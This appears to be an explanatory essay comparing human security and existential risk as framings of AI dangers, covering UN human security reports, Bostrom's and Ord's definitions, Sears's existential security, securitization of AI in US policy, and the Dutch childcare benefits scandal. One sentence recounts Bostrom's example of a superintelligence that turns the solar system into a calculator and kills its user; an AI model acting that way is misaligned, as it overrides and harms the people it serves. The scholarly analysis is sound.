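# Human security and existential risk as two framings of the dangers of artificial intelligence

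## What do "human security" and "existential risk" mean?

Human security and existential risk are two framings of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), though writers also apply both concepts to many other dangers. A framing is a way of describing a problem that determines what counts as a threat, whom it threatens and what response fits. Human security is an approach that treats the safety, livelihood and dignity of individual people and communities as the purpose of security policy. Diplomats and development economists worked it out at the United Nations from the 1990s on. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The present definition comes mainly from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

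### Human security

For most of the twentieth century, "security" in international politics meant the security of states. It concerned their borders, their armies and, during the cold war, the avoidance of nuclear war. The best-known attempt to change that meaning is the *Human Development Report 1994*, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN agency that works on poverty and development. The report's chief architect was the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq. According to the development scholar Des Gasper (2020), Haq had earlier tried to put people back at the centre of discussions of economic growth, and now wanted to do the same for security.

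His team noted that by 1994 the cold war was over and many conflicts ran within countries instead of between them. Most people, the team argued, felt insecure because of worries in daily life, such as whether they would have enough to eat, keep their jobs or be tortured by the police. UNDP's field offices had asked people around the world what security meant to them. A schoolgirl in Ghana said she would feel secure when she could walk the streets at night without being raped. A shoe-mender in Thailand said his family felt secure when the children had enough to eat.

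UNDP concluded from this that policy should move from protecting territory to protecting people, and should seek security through development instead of weapons. It even wrote that the prospect of nuclear suicide "was always exaggerated", whereas the threat of global poverty was real and persistent. It defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden and hurtful disruptions in daily life, at home, at work or in the community. UNDP distinguished this from human development, its older term for widening people's choices. Human security means that people can use their choices safely and be fairly confident that they will not lose them tomorrow.

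UNDP also insisted on prevention. It argued that a few billion dollars of early spending on primary health care and family planning education could have helped contain HIV/AIDS, which cost the world roughly $240 billion during the 1980s.

The threats fall under seven headings, which UNDP illustrated with figures from its own time:

- Economic security is an assured basic income, from work or in the last resort from a public safety net. Perhaps a quarter of the world's people had one.
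- Food security is physical and economic access to food at all times. In the Bengal famine of 1943 between two and three million people died, although the supply of grain per head was 9% higher than in 1941; rural labourers could no longer afford it.
- Health security covers disease and access to care. Developing countries had one doctor for nearly 7,000 people, industrial countries one for 400.
- Environmental security depends on a healthy physical environment. About 1.3 billion people in developing countries lacked clean water in 1990.
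- Personal security is safety from physical violence, whether it comes from a state, a gang or a husband. By one estimate a third of wives in developing countries suffered battering.
- Community security is the protection that people draw from belonging to a group, and the safety of the group itself. As many as 125,000 Tuareg nomads starved in the Sahara during the drought of the 1970s, when it had become much harder to move herds to distant water.
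- Political security is life in a society that honours basic human rights. A 1993 survey by Amnesty International found repression, systematic torture, ill treatment or disappearances in 110 countries.

The categories overlap. The Tuareg case, for example, is as much about food as about community, and UNDP expected a threat in one category to spread to the others.

Human security draws on two older phrases, "freedom from fear" and "freedom from want". The first broadly means safety from violence and repression, and the second means safety from poverty and deprivation. Sadako Ogata, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, traced both to the "four freedoms" that President Roosevelt set out in a 1941 speech. When the United Nations was founded in 1945, the US secretary of state told his government that peace depended on both. He warned that nothing in the UN Charter could make the world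 secure from war if men and women had no security in their homes and jobs. In UNDP's view, the UN later gave more weight to fear than to want. Dignity has since been added to the two freedoms, and UNDP's *2022 Special Report on Human Security* extends the list to a life free from "want, fear, anxiety and indignity".

Supporters of the idea have never agreed on how much of this counts as "security". The narrow school confines it to violence: civil war, genocide and the forced displacement of populations. The broad school adds hunger, disease and natural disasters, arguing that these kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined. Some of its members also add economic insecurity and threats to dignity. The Human Security Report, a survey of violence around the world, used the narrow version. Its reasons were that other annual publications already covered poverty, disease and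 the environment, and that a concept that lumps genocide together with affronts to dignity is of little use for policy analysis. It still treated the two schools as complementary. *Concepts of Human Security* (Gasper, 2011) concludes from the many rival definitions that there is "not a single concept but a family with many variants". Anyone who calls something a human security problem therefore has to say which variant they mean. Mass unemployment, for example, is a human security problem on the broad reading but at most a cause of one on the narrow reading.

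The most influential attempt at a definition after 1994 is the Commission on Human Security's *Human Security Now* (2003). The Japanese government initiated the Commission, an independent body led by Ogata and the economist Amartya Sen. The report defined human security as protecting "the vital core of all human lives" in ways that enhance freedom and fulfilment. The Commission deliberately did not list the elementary rights and freedoms that make up this core, because what people consider vital varies between individuals and societies. It limited the relevant threats to those that are both critical, meaning severe, and pervasive, meaning widespread. These threats need not be sudden, so chronic destitution counts as much as a financial crash.

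The Commission paired protection, which shields people from dangers they cannot control, with empowerment, which strengthens their ability to act for themselves. It argued that the focus must stay on the individual because a household or an ethnic group may discriminate against its own members, especially women. It still wanted to keep state security, and held that state security and human security depend on each other, even though a state can fail or threaten its own people.

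Governments took longer to agree on a meaning. At a world summit in 2005 they promised to discuss the idea, but the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2010) did little more than note "different views" about it. Member states reached a common understanding on 10 September 2012, when they adopted a second resolution with the same title, 66/290, without a vote. They agreed that human security is an approach to help states identify and address "widespread and cross-cutting challenges" to their people's survival, livelihood and dignity. They affirmed that all individuals, and vulnerable people in particular, are entitled to freedom from fear and freedom from want. They also agreed that responses should centre on people, fit the local context and aim at prevention.

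The same resolution limits the concept. States agreed that human security involves no threat or use of force and no coercive measures, and that it does not replace state security. They distinguished it from the responsibility to protect, the doctrine under which other countries may step in when a government fails to shield its population from atrocities such as genocide. Governments keep the primary role, and international support comes at their request. Even projects funded by the UN Trust Fund for Human Security need the consent of the state concerned. Above all, the resolution places no additional legal obligations on states, so it gives people endangered by their own government an agreed vocabulary but no new legal claim.

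### Existential risk

The modern definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom, then at Yale, described the size of any risk along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly each of them would suffer, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Scope and intensity together give a grid of six boxes, which he filled with examples:

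| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable harm may be enormous, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal harm either destroys its victims or severely and permanently reduces their chance of living as they would wish. Bostrom counted a life sentence in prison as a terminal harm to one person. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

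Most writers now use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom called such harm "endurable", and his examples included a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such events could be terminal for particular peoples. On his account, a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster, though it might destroy the cities attacked. Existential disasters differ from catastrophic ones because their harm to humanity is permanent, so a death toll alone is not enough to tell them apart.

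Bostrom uses "probability" to mean probability given the evidence people have at the time. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that detonating it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule out that outcome at the time.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves found several faults in defining existential risk as the risk of human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will one day be unable to sustain life, so the definition must refer to premature extinction, a qualifier Bostrom had included in his own definition in a 2013 paper. It would also not obviously be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species with the same capacity for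 thought and feeling. Changing the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent and sentient life from Earth addresses these faults, but still leaves out cases that analysts fear about as much. Greaves gives three: a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation; an oppressive regime that uses technology to rule the whole world for ever; and climate change so extreme that the planet can permanently support far fewer people.

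Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*) and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value. His definition emphasises humanity, but he explicitly leaves room for the value of other animals, the environment and whatever species might succeed ours.

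One difficulty with any definition of this kind is that nobody can observe permanence. Greaves imagines an observer just after a dictatorship has taken over the world with the help of AI. Even if the regime seems firmly in place, the observer cannot be certain that it will last. One remedy is to define the catastrophe by expected value, the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The takeover then counts as existential if, on the available evidence, it removes most of the future's expected value.

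The other difficulty concerns values. Greaves counts anything about as bad as premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, but people disagree about how bad extinction would be. That depends partly on whether it matters that future people never come to exist, and partly on how heavily suffering weighs against happiness. People who disagree on those points may agree that a permanent global tyranny would be an existential catastrophe but disagree about whether extinction would be one.

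### The two terms and AI

Bostrom's 2002 list of ways the world might end included "badly programmed superintelligence", an AI far more capable than any human. In Bostrom's example, the AI is told to solve a mathematical problem, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine and kills the person who asked. In 2023 Greaves named advanced AI alongside nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as a standard source of existential risk. The term "human security" has been slower to enter writing about AI. UNDP's 2022 special report listed digital technologies among the threats that had grown more prominent, but few authors who write about AI use the term. Many more share its concerns but write about them as AI ethics or human rights.

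## What does each framing protect, and from what?

Scholars of international security call the thing that a policy should protect its "referent object". In human security it is the individual person, and in writing about existential risk it is humanity as a whole. A full comparison also has to cover what threatens the referent object, who should protect it and how, but the term "existential risk" names a danger and leaves open what anyone should do about it. In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that governments had two frameworks for security policy, national security and human security, and that neither suited dangers to the whole species. He proposed a third, "existential security".

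The last column of the table follows Sears. The human security column draws on the UN texts and the report of the Commission on Human Security. The national security column draws mainly on *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), an article on nuclear politics.

| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referent object | The nation state | Individual people and their communities | Humankind |
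| Core value | Survival of the state | Survival, livelihood and dignity | Survival of humanity |
| Main threats | Hostile states and other adversaries | Violence, hunger, disease, repression, sudden disruption of daily life | Dangers of human making that could end civilisation or the species |
| Time span | Chiefly the present generation | People's lives now, with early prevention | Many generations |
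| Who acts | Governments and their armed forces | Governments first, with outside help at their request, and people themselves | Nation states and global political institutions |
| Means | Military strength, alliances, deterrence | Protection and empowerment, without force or coercion | Mutual restraint, resilience and a broad range of capabilities |

Sears's "existential threats" differ somewhat from existential risks in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. Sears counts only threats that originate in human action, which excludes asteroids. He sets the lower limit at the collapse of civilisation, whereas Bostrom requires the damage to be permanent. His framework also leaves out permanent worldwide tyranny, including the AI-assisted dictatorship that Greaves imagines, because it is neither collapse nor extinction.

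### Why Sears wanted a third framework

Sears wrote that human security has "serious limitations" when it comes to existential threats. According to *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry's (2023) critical appreciation of his work, he compared the frameworks by scale, referent object, priority threats and means. The UN's own texts support his criticism on several of these points. Human security programmes depend on each government's consent, but a virus engineered in one country can kill people in all the others. UNDP also started from the worries people already had, and a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is unlikely to rank high among them. This may be why it played down nuclear war in 1994.

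Responsibility is also very uneven. Sears concluded in a later paper that the United States, Russia and China have the material capacity to destroy humanity, as his colleague Belfield recalled in *Nathan Sears* (2023). Protecting people from the actions of these three great powers requires the powers to restrain themselves, which the 2012 UN resolution on human security cannot compel.

Sears thought national security was a worse framing, since the way states pursue it could increase the danger. Lewis-Jones describes national security as security "against" a threatening other who must be deterred. A government that deters its rivals with nuclear weapons accepts some chance of a war that would destroy its own population along with everyone else's. Lewis-Jones cites a wargame in which researchers at a Washington think tank and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology played through an American–Chinese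 war over Taiwan 15 times. Three of the runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. These results do not establish how likely such an exchange is, but they show that players pursuing ordinary military aims can end up in one.

Sears took the argument further in his doctoral dissertation, which asked why states so often fail to act together against dangers to everyone. No world authority can act on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. When they think mainly in terms of national security, they put their own power ahead of dealing with the common danger. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), Sears regarded this as the main reason past efforts had failed.

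But national and existential security need not conflict. A nuclear winter, in which soot darkens the sky and harvests collapse, would destroy states as well as the species. Lewis-Jones therefore concludes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest. Belfield draws the same lesson from Sears's work.

### Can human security cover extinction?

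An event that killed everyone would violate the security of each person. Neither the UN's definition of human security nor the Commission's excludes such an event, so the need for a separate framework is not obvious.

Jonathan Granoff heads the Global Security Institute, which works against nuclear weapons. In *Human Security*, he calls human security the framework that humanity needs to survive. He discusses nuclear weapons, pandemics and the ruin of the natural world, but not AI. Nine states hold more than 13,000 nuclear weapons, he writes, and the soot from exploding 1% of them could end modern civilisation by wrecking agriculture. That estimate is pessimistic. Lewis-Jones, who shares his alarm, cites research estimating that a regional nuclear war would cause deaths on the scale of the Second World War and significant changes to the climate.

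Granoff's argument does not depend on the exact figure. He holds that states exist to meet people's needs, and that a state defended by weapons that would kill its citizens has become "an idol". No state can protect its people from a pandemic or a dying ocean by itself, so a government that puts people first has to cooperate with other governments. Granoff does not want to abolish nations or armies, and he supports the military defence of Ukraine. His model is the 1985 Geneva summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war and pledged not to seek military advantage over each other. Their agreement closely resembles the mutual restraint Sears recommended.

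Nurse takes a similar position to Granoff in *Human Security and Existential Threats*, making it a key priority for human security to prevent threats to human civilisation. She includes natural dangers such as meteorites, which Sears left out. Writers in the human security tradition can therefore treat extinction as their concern, and some already do. Lewis-Jones moves partly towards their position in an undated draft, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, which says, citing Sears, that existential security incorporates aspects of human security.

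The two frameworks still lead to different judgments when the fate of individuals differs from the fate of the species. If a pandemic killed half of the world's population and the survivors rebuilt within a century, it would be one of the worst imaginable failures of human security, but not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If people everywhere instead freely chose to have no children, and the last generation lived out its life in comfort, humanity would go extinct and its potential would be lost, but it is hard to name anyone whose security this would violate. Nurse wants to protect the well-being of future generations, but that is a concern for people who will exist and does not settle how bad it would be if nobody did.

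The two framings also differ over societal collapse. Lewis-Jones says that existential security "dismisses the value of human futures" in which advanced civilisation has collapsed. Few defenders of human security could accept that, because the survivors would be exactly the people whose food, health and safety they care about.

Granoff's argument reduces Sears's contrast mostly to differences over priority and over what makes extinction bad. Human security can cover an extinction that kills people, for the same reason that it covers a famine. But it gives no reason to put a small chance of extinction ahead of a famine already under way. Its critics see this as a flaw, though its supporters may well see it as a merit.

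### How an issue becomes a security issue

Sears wanted more than a new definition. He wanted governments to treat dangers to humanity with the urgency they reserve for war, and he took his account of how that happens from securitization theory. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set the theory out in 1998, and scholars know their approach as the Copenhagen School. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. It proceeds in steps:

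1. A speaker with some authority, such as a government or a scientific body, makes a claim about a danger.
2. The speaker describes the danger as a threat to survival that will not wait.
3. The speaker names a referent object that the danger threatens and that people value, such as the nation.
4. An audience accepts or rejects the claim.
5. If the audience accepts it, the speaker gains the legitimacy to take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal procedures.

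The theorists use "existential threat" for a threat to the survival of any referent object, including a single state, which makes it a much looser term than existential risk. They also leave aside whether the danger is real, because they study whether the claim persuades people. Rita Floyd, a later theorist whose work Lewis-Jones describes in his draft, rejects that neutrality as a guide to conduct and holds that securitization is morally permissible only if the threat objectively exists. Her condition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about whether the threat exists.

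In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that illustrates the steps of securitization. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The speaker is a group with scientific standing, the referent object is humanity and the threat is extinction. The last step, a call for exceptional measures, is less clear because the statement does not contain one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who classify the statement as "macrosecuritization", the term for securitization on a global scale, infer this step from the comparison with nuclear war, a danger that has historically led to exceptional forms of control.

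Belfield recalls that Sears's paper provoked a long debate in 2020 at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He writes that securitization might be necessary to get states to act, but that it could also justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

### Objections to securing "humanity"

Hobson works at the same Cambridge centre, so his critique with Corry, of the University of Leeds, comes partly from inside the field. They credit Sears with the first explicit account of security in the study of existential risk, but object to three parts of it.

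Hobson and Corry object to "humanity" as a referent object because it hides inequality. Some people are far more exposed to extreme risks than others, and some do far more to produce them. Those who drew the category's boundaries have also excluded people they called "savages", and have committed violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. Somebody has to decide what "humanity" needs, and Hobson and Corry expect that role to fall to "a global security elite" working within existing hierarchies.

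Sears died before this criticism was published, but he had conceded part of it in 2020. He told Belfield that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference", that communities might rank threats differently, and that a global priority demanded a global discussion. His position does allow the reply that extinction would spare nobody, so even people with very unequal lives share an interest in preventing it. He also avoided blaming everyone equally by naming three states as the ones able to destroy humanity. The reply is weaker for the collapse of civilisation, which he also counted as a threat, because wealth and location would probably strongly affect who survived.

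Hobson and Corry also object that Sears treats risks as if they were threats. In their sense, a threat looms and is connected to the harm by a direct chain of causes, while a risk is one of endless conditions that might make harm possible later. If governments answer risks with the exceptional powers they claim against threats, those powers may become permanent and spread into more and more of life. Hobson and Corry point to Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as a case where this reasoning ends in surveillance of the whole planet. Sears could answer that he limited his framework to the gravest dangers and relied on mutual restraint. But that limits only the outcomes he would guard against, not the activities that might lead to them, so research, publishing and writing software could all come under suspicion.

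The deepest objection concerns the theory's origins. Sears wrote that the logic of security stays the same whatever the referent object. Hobson and Corry reply that Wæver derived that logic from a particular history, in which ministries of war became institutions of "national security" from about 1940, above all in the United States. Emergency measures and a division between "us" and "them" came with it. Applying the same practices to the planet would require either something like a world state or powerful states acting in humanity's name. Sears listed nation states and global institutions as the actors, so he did not depend on a world state. But he found that everything depends on agreement among the great powers, which makes the worry about powerful states harder to dismiss.

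These criticisms also apply to human security, though unevenly. Wæver first directed his objection at scholars who wanted security to cover poverty, the environment and gender equality, which is much of what UNDP proposed in 1994. He thought they had not considered how the language of security would affect those fields. Hobson and Corry add that liberal states have justified wars as a way of securing life and "the human". In 2012, UN member states addressed part of this problem by excluding force and coercion from human security. The drawback is that the word "security" adds urgency to the policy but no new powers. The complaint about hidden inequality has less force against human security, which starts from the individual.

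### The securitization of AI in the United States

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, tested how far this language has spread to AI. They collected 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press, and coded each passage by theme. Following Corry, they separated threat-based texts, which name an adversary and call for urgent action, from risk-based texts, which describe possible future harms and propose precautions.

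The government documents differ in this way. The table gives the share of all coded passages in two of them, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress.

| Theme | Executive order, 2023 | Security commission, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
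| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report refers to China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts contained no securitizing language. The scientific groups mostly described AI as a danger to humanity. One exception is the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, which presents the United States as threatened by rivals such as China.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute threat-based language mainly to geopolitical rivalry and to the mandates of military and defence bodies. Risk-based language comes from administrative agencies, which already have regulatory tools and tend to turn an unusual danger into routine work. Scientists drive the global version, using their expertise to win over governments and international organisations. The party in power may also matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first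 term, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this inconclusive and note that one of his 2020 orders was mostly about risk.

The study uses 25 texts from one country, chosen by the authors, so it can show that these ways of speaking exist but not how common they are. It also sorts the texts by two referent objects, the nation and humanity, so it cannot show how often American institutions discuss AI as a danger to individual people. Finding human security in the debate would require a different set of categories.

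The consequences described here are mostly projections from theory and from other technologies. Threat-based national securitization encourages states to militarize AI and spend more on a race, which makes them less cautious and makes agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, a state that feared falling behind for good might attack a rival's data centres. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to speed up development of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Risk-based securitization instead produces a constant, diffuse sense of insecurity that people come to accept as normal.

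But they do not always share Sears's pessimism about national security. A government that makes AI companies guard their most advanced models against Chinese theft also makes it harder for terrorists to obtain them. Requiring checks on synthetic DNA orders for fear of an attack at home also reduces the danger abroad. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, since states first gave up their programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. That example calls for caution because, as Belfield notes, the Soviet Union cheated on the convention and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

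Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should handle AI as a risk to manage, and over time bring it into ordinary politics. This is compatible with Hobson and Corry's warning about risk, because Hobson and Corry fear exceptional powers applied to endless risks, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want routine regulation with as few exceptional powers as possible. They argue that governments can do much without securitizing AI. For example, Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and regulators ask for similar reports from drug makers and the aviation industry. But they think a government probably could not introduce registration, monitoring and government control of every AI system above a certain capability unless it had first persuaded people that AI was a security threat.

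## How is human security analysis applied to AI?

Most writers who explicitly apply human security to AI work in or close to the United Nations. An early attempt is the policy report summarised in Digital Watch's *Digital human security 2020 in the age of AI* (2018), which sought to extend UNDP's 1994 concept to technological threats such as fake news. UNDP did so itself in its 2022 special report.

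### UNDP's 2022 special report

UNDP published its special report, *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene*, in 2022. "Anthropocene" is a proposed name for the age in which human activity disrupts the planet's natural processes. The report starts from the puzzle that, just before Covid-19, people were on average living longer, healthier and wealthier lives than ever, yet more than six in seven felt moderately or very insecure. UNDP calculated this figure from the World Values Survey, an international series of opinion polls. Even in the most developed countries, fewer than a quarter of people felt secure. The most insecure people were also three times less likely to find others trustworthy.

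These figures measure insecurity in general, so they cannot show that digital technology caused any of it. They do support the narrower point that better health and higher incomes alone do not make people feel safe.

UNDP named digital technology as one of four growing threats, along with violent conflict, inequality between groups and overstretched health systems. Its chapter on digital technology came out several months before ChatGPT and mostly covers AI that ranks, classifies and selects people. Programs that detect skin cancer, for example, tend to be less precise for Black patients because developers trained them mainly on pictures of light skin. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that discriminated against women.

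UNDP paid as much attention to people who work under the direction of software. Drivers for taxi apps worked 65 hours a week on average. They told researchers that refusing a trip would damage their ratings, and that they could lose bonuses, future work or their accounts as a result. In a survey of one union's members, 67% were "not at all confident" that they understood how their employer used data on their performance.

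UNDP also warned that governments that use more surveillance to fight hate speech or terrorist propaganda online may threaten the civil liberties of the people they mean to protect.

The chapter does not discuss AI as a cause of human extinction. Elsewhere in the report, UNDP cites Ord's estimate that, for the first time in history, the existential threats to humankind come from human activity instead of nature, but uses it to introduce climate change and other damage to the planet.

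The Commission on Human Security paired protection with empowerment. UNDP added solidarity, which it defined as a commitment to work together on the challenges of the Anthropocene, reasoning that no state can guarantee its people's security alone. This also applies to AI, because companies elsewhere design most of the digital products that developing countries use, and those countries have little influence over security standards. UNDP acknowledged that solidarity might seem inadequate compared with something more binding, but argued that laws also depend on what people believe, and that people respond more to appeals to protect others from danger than to appeals to share wealth.

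UNDP put agency, people's ability to act on their own values and take part in decisions, at the centre of all three. An automated system may therefore make good decisions about people and still reduce their human security if it leaves them no say.

### Benefits as well as harms

*AI For Human Security* (Corrigan, 2024), a brief from the Technical University of Munich, uses the narrow reading of human security, which covers only freedom from fear. Corrigan left out freedom from want because it was too broad for one brief and her institute had already written about AI in health care, farming and education. The brief examines the use of AI to protect civilians in war, manage humanitarian crises, protect human rights, and prevent mass atrocities.

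Corrigan's interest in benefits sets the brief apart from most writing on AI harms. The UN's refugee agency has built Project Jetson, a system that predicts when people will flee their homes. The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation uses machine learning to forecast extreme weather, and allocates resources automatically when a forecast passes a set threshold. The World Food Programme combines weather, conflict, price and other data to track hunger in near real time. Hunger normally falls under freedom from want, so the brief, though limited to freedom from fear, does not keep the two separate. Corrigan's evidence for these benefits comes largely from the organisations that run the tools, and it covers what the tools can do, not how many people they have helped.

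Her main worry was that the same tool can protect or endanger people depending on who uses it. Facial recognition can reunite a lost child with its parents in a refugee camp, but it can help a government find members of an ethnic group it wants to persecute. Refugees cannot freely consent to monitoring if food or shelter depends on it. Software trained on satellite images from one region may fail to recognise a school or hospital in another, so it would protect some civilians better than others. She concluded that AI should be used in war only to avoid harm, though she saw value in systems that help armies tell hospitals from military targets.

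### The 2025 Human Development Report

In preparing its next major report, UNDP held a colloquium at UN headquarters called "Human Security at 30: New Horizons in the AI Age". According to UNDP's *HDRO colloquium explores “Human Security and AI for Human Development”*, Ord argued there that the countries that develop a powerful technology will probably capture an unequal share of its benefits, while an existential risk falls equally on everyone. Rita Singh, a scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed that AI itself could destroy humanity. "Humanity is going to destroy humanity if we don't take action," she said. Both thought human security could help manage the risks.

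Human security is much less prominent in the report that followed, UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), where the main concept is human development. In the foreword, which does not mention human security, Achim Steiner, then head of UNDP, argued that people decide what AI becomes through the way they design and use it. According to CADE's *Human Development Report 2025*, a summary for civil society groups, UNDP recommends an economy in which people work with AI instead of competing against it, innovation that deliberately serves human development, and investment in education and health care. These recommendations are mostly about opportunity. Human security analysis would also cover what happens to people when a system goes wrong and they have nothing to fall back on.

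Steiner also criticised headlines and policies that "fixate" on a distant utopia or dystopia, and called such views deterministic and disempowering. That objection applies to anyone who thinks the future is already settled, but less to Ord, who also treats the outcome as a matter of choice when he estimates the probability of a catastrophe and wants governments to reduce it.

### Who else shares the concern

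Later that year, UNDP returned to the concept by name in *Human Security in the Digital Context* (2025), a short note on the groups that digital systems put at risk and on open-source software, which anyone may inspect, use, modify and share. Authors at United Nations University count digital security, including protection from algorithmic bias, as a core component of human security. The academic literature is thinner. Petri (2025), in *Reclaiming Human Security in an Age of Global Fragility*, lists "datafication" among the pressures changing the concept, but the article surveys ideas rather than studying particular systems.

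UNDP and Corrigan rely heavily on the larger group who share these concerns but don't use the term "human security". They draw on AI ethics research, such as measurements of bias in facial recognition, and on the work of human rights organisations such as Amnesty International. The human security literature on AI therefore mostly organises evidence gathered by others.

Human security analysis does organise that evidence differently from human rights work. A human rights lawyer asks which right someone violated, who had the duty to respect it, and what remedy the victim can claim, which can lead to a court order. A human security analyst asks how badly the person is affected and how far the harm spreads, even if the harm is legal.

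### The steps of an analysis

The main principles of the human security approach are to consider all threats together and to promote both protection and empowerment. UNDP has not published a fixed procedure for analysing an AI system, but an analyst can derive five steps from the approach's general principles.

1. **Identify who is exposed, and why.** The 2025 UNDP note names low-income people whose postcodes or credit histories count against them when they look for work, loans or housing. It also names migrants, whose payments and travel cards reveal their movements, and older people who struggle with services that have moved online.
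2. **Work out which of the seven components of human security the system affects.** Software that sets the pace in a warehouse can affect economic security, because workers fear dismissal, and health security, because they get injured.
3. **Trace how one harm leads to another.** A driver who turns down a trip gets a lower rating and then less work. If the law treats the driver as self-employed, social protection may not make up for the lost income.
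4. **Ask what protection from above would help.** This covers what governments, courts and employers can do, such as limiting the data that a system may use or requiring a person to review its decisions.
5. **Ask what empowerment from below would help.** People may need to see their records, understand a decision, find a lawyer or organise with others.

Solidarity mainly affects the last two steps, when the company that built the system or the people it harms are in another country.

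### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of these steps, because official bodies have investigated it in detail and the harm went far beyond the decision that started it. Working parents could claim an allowance covering much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority paid it in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and settled the amount afterwards. After cases of organised benefit fraud caused a political outcry in 2013, ministers and parliament pressed for tougher checks.

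**Who was exposed.** In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International described the risk-classification model that the authority began using in 2013. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them what had raised a score. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

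The tax authority also investigated groups without using the model. In 2014 its anti-fraud team stopped payments to parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, many of them of Turkish descent. The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 of these families.

The government at first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Roughly 70,000 people later applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000 of them as victims. Most of the families had low incomes, according to Amnesty.

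**Components of human security affected.** Parents lost economic security first, because they lost the allowance and then had to repay earlier years. Years of stress harmed their health. The use of nationality affected community security by putting members of minorities under suspicion as a group. Political security, which includes respect for basic rights, suffered because parents could not find out what they had done wrong. Food security was at risk wherever debt reduced a household's budget. Only environmental security seems to have been unaffected.

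**How the harms connected.** The damage usually built up in a sequence:

- The authority suspended the allowance while it investigated, so parents had to pay the full cost of childcare or give up work to look after their children.
- If any paperwork or part of the parents' own contribution was missing, the authority often reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.
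- Officials marked many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.
- The authority then withheld other benefits or seized wages. Parents fell behind on their rent, and some lost their homes.
- Many parents reported depression, broken relationships or the loss of their jobs.

The last links in such a chain are the hardest to prove. Statistics Netherlands found that more than 1,600 children of affected parents had lived in care at some point between 2015 and 2021, and many people blamed the scandal. But when the agency compared affected families with similar ones in 2022, it found no evidence that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely. Families already in difficulty may have been more likely to get caught up in the scandal. The comparison does not rule out that some children went into care because of the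 debts, but it is a reason not to assume that everything that later happened to a victim was an effect of the system.

The remedies came late. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, reversed its earlier position and ruled that the tax authority had to consider proportionality when it reclaimed childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee published a damning report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and later cancelled many of their debts. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

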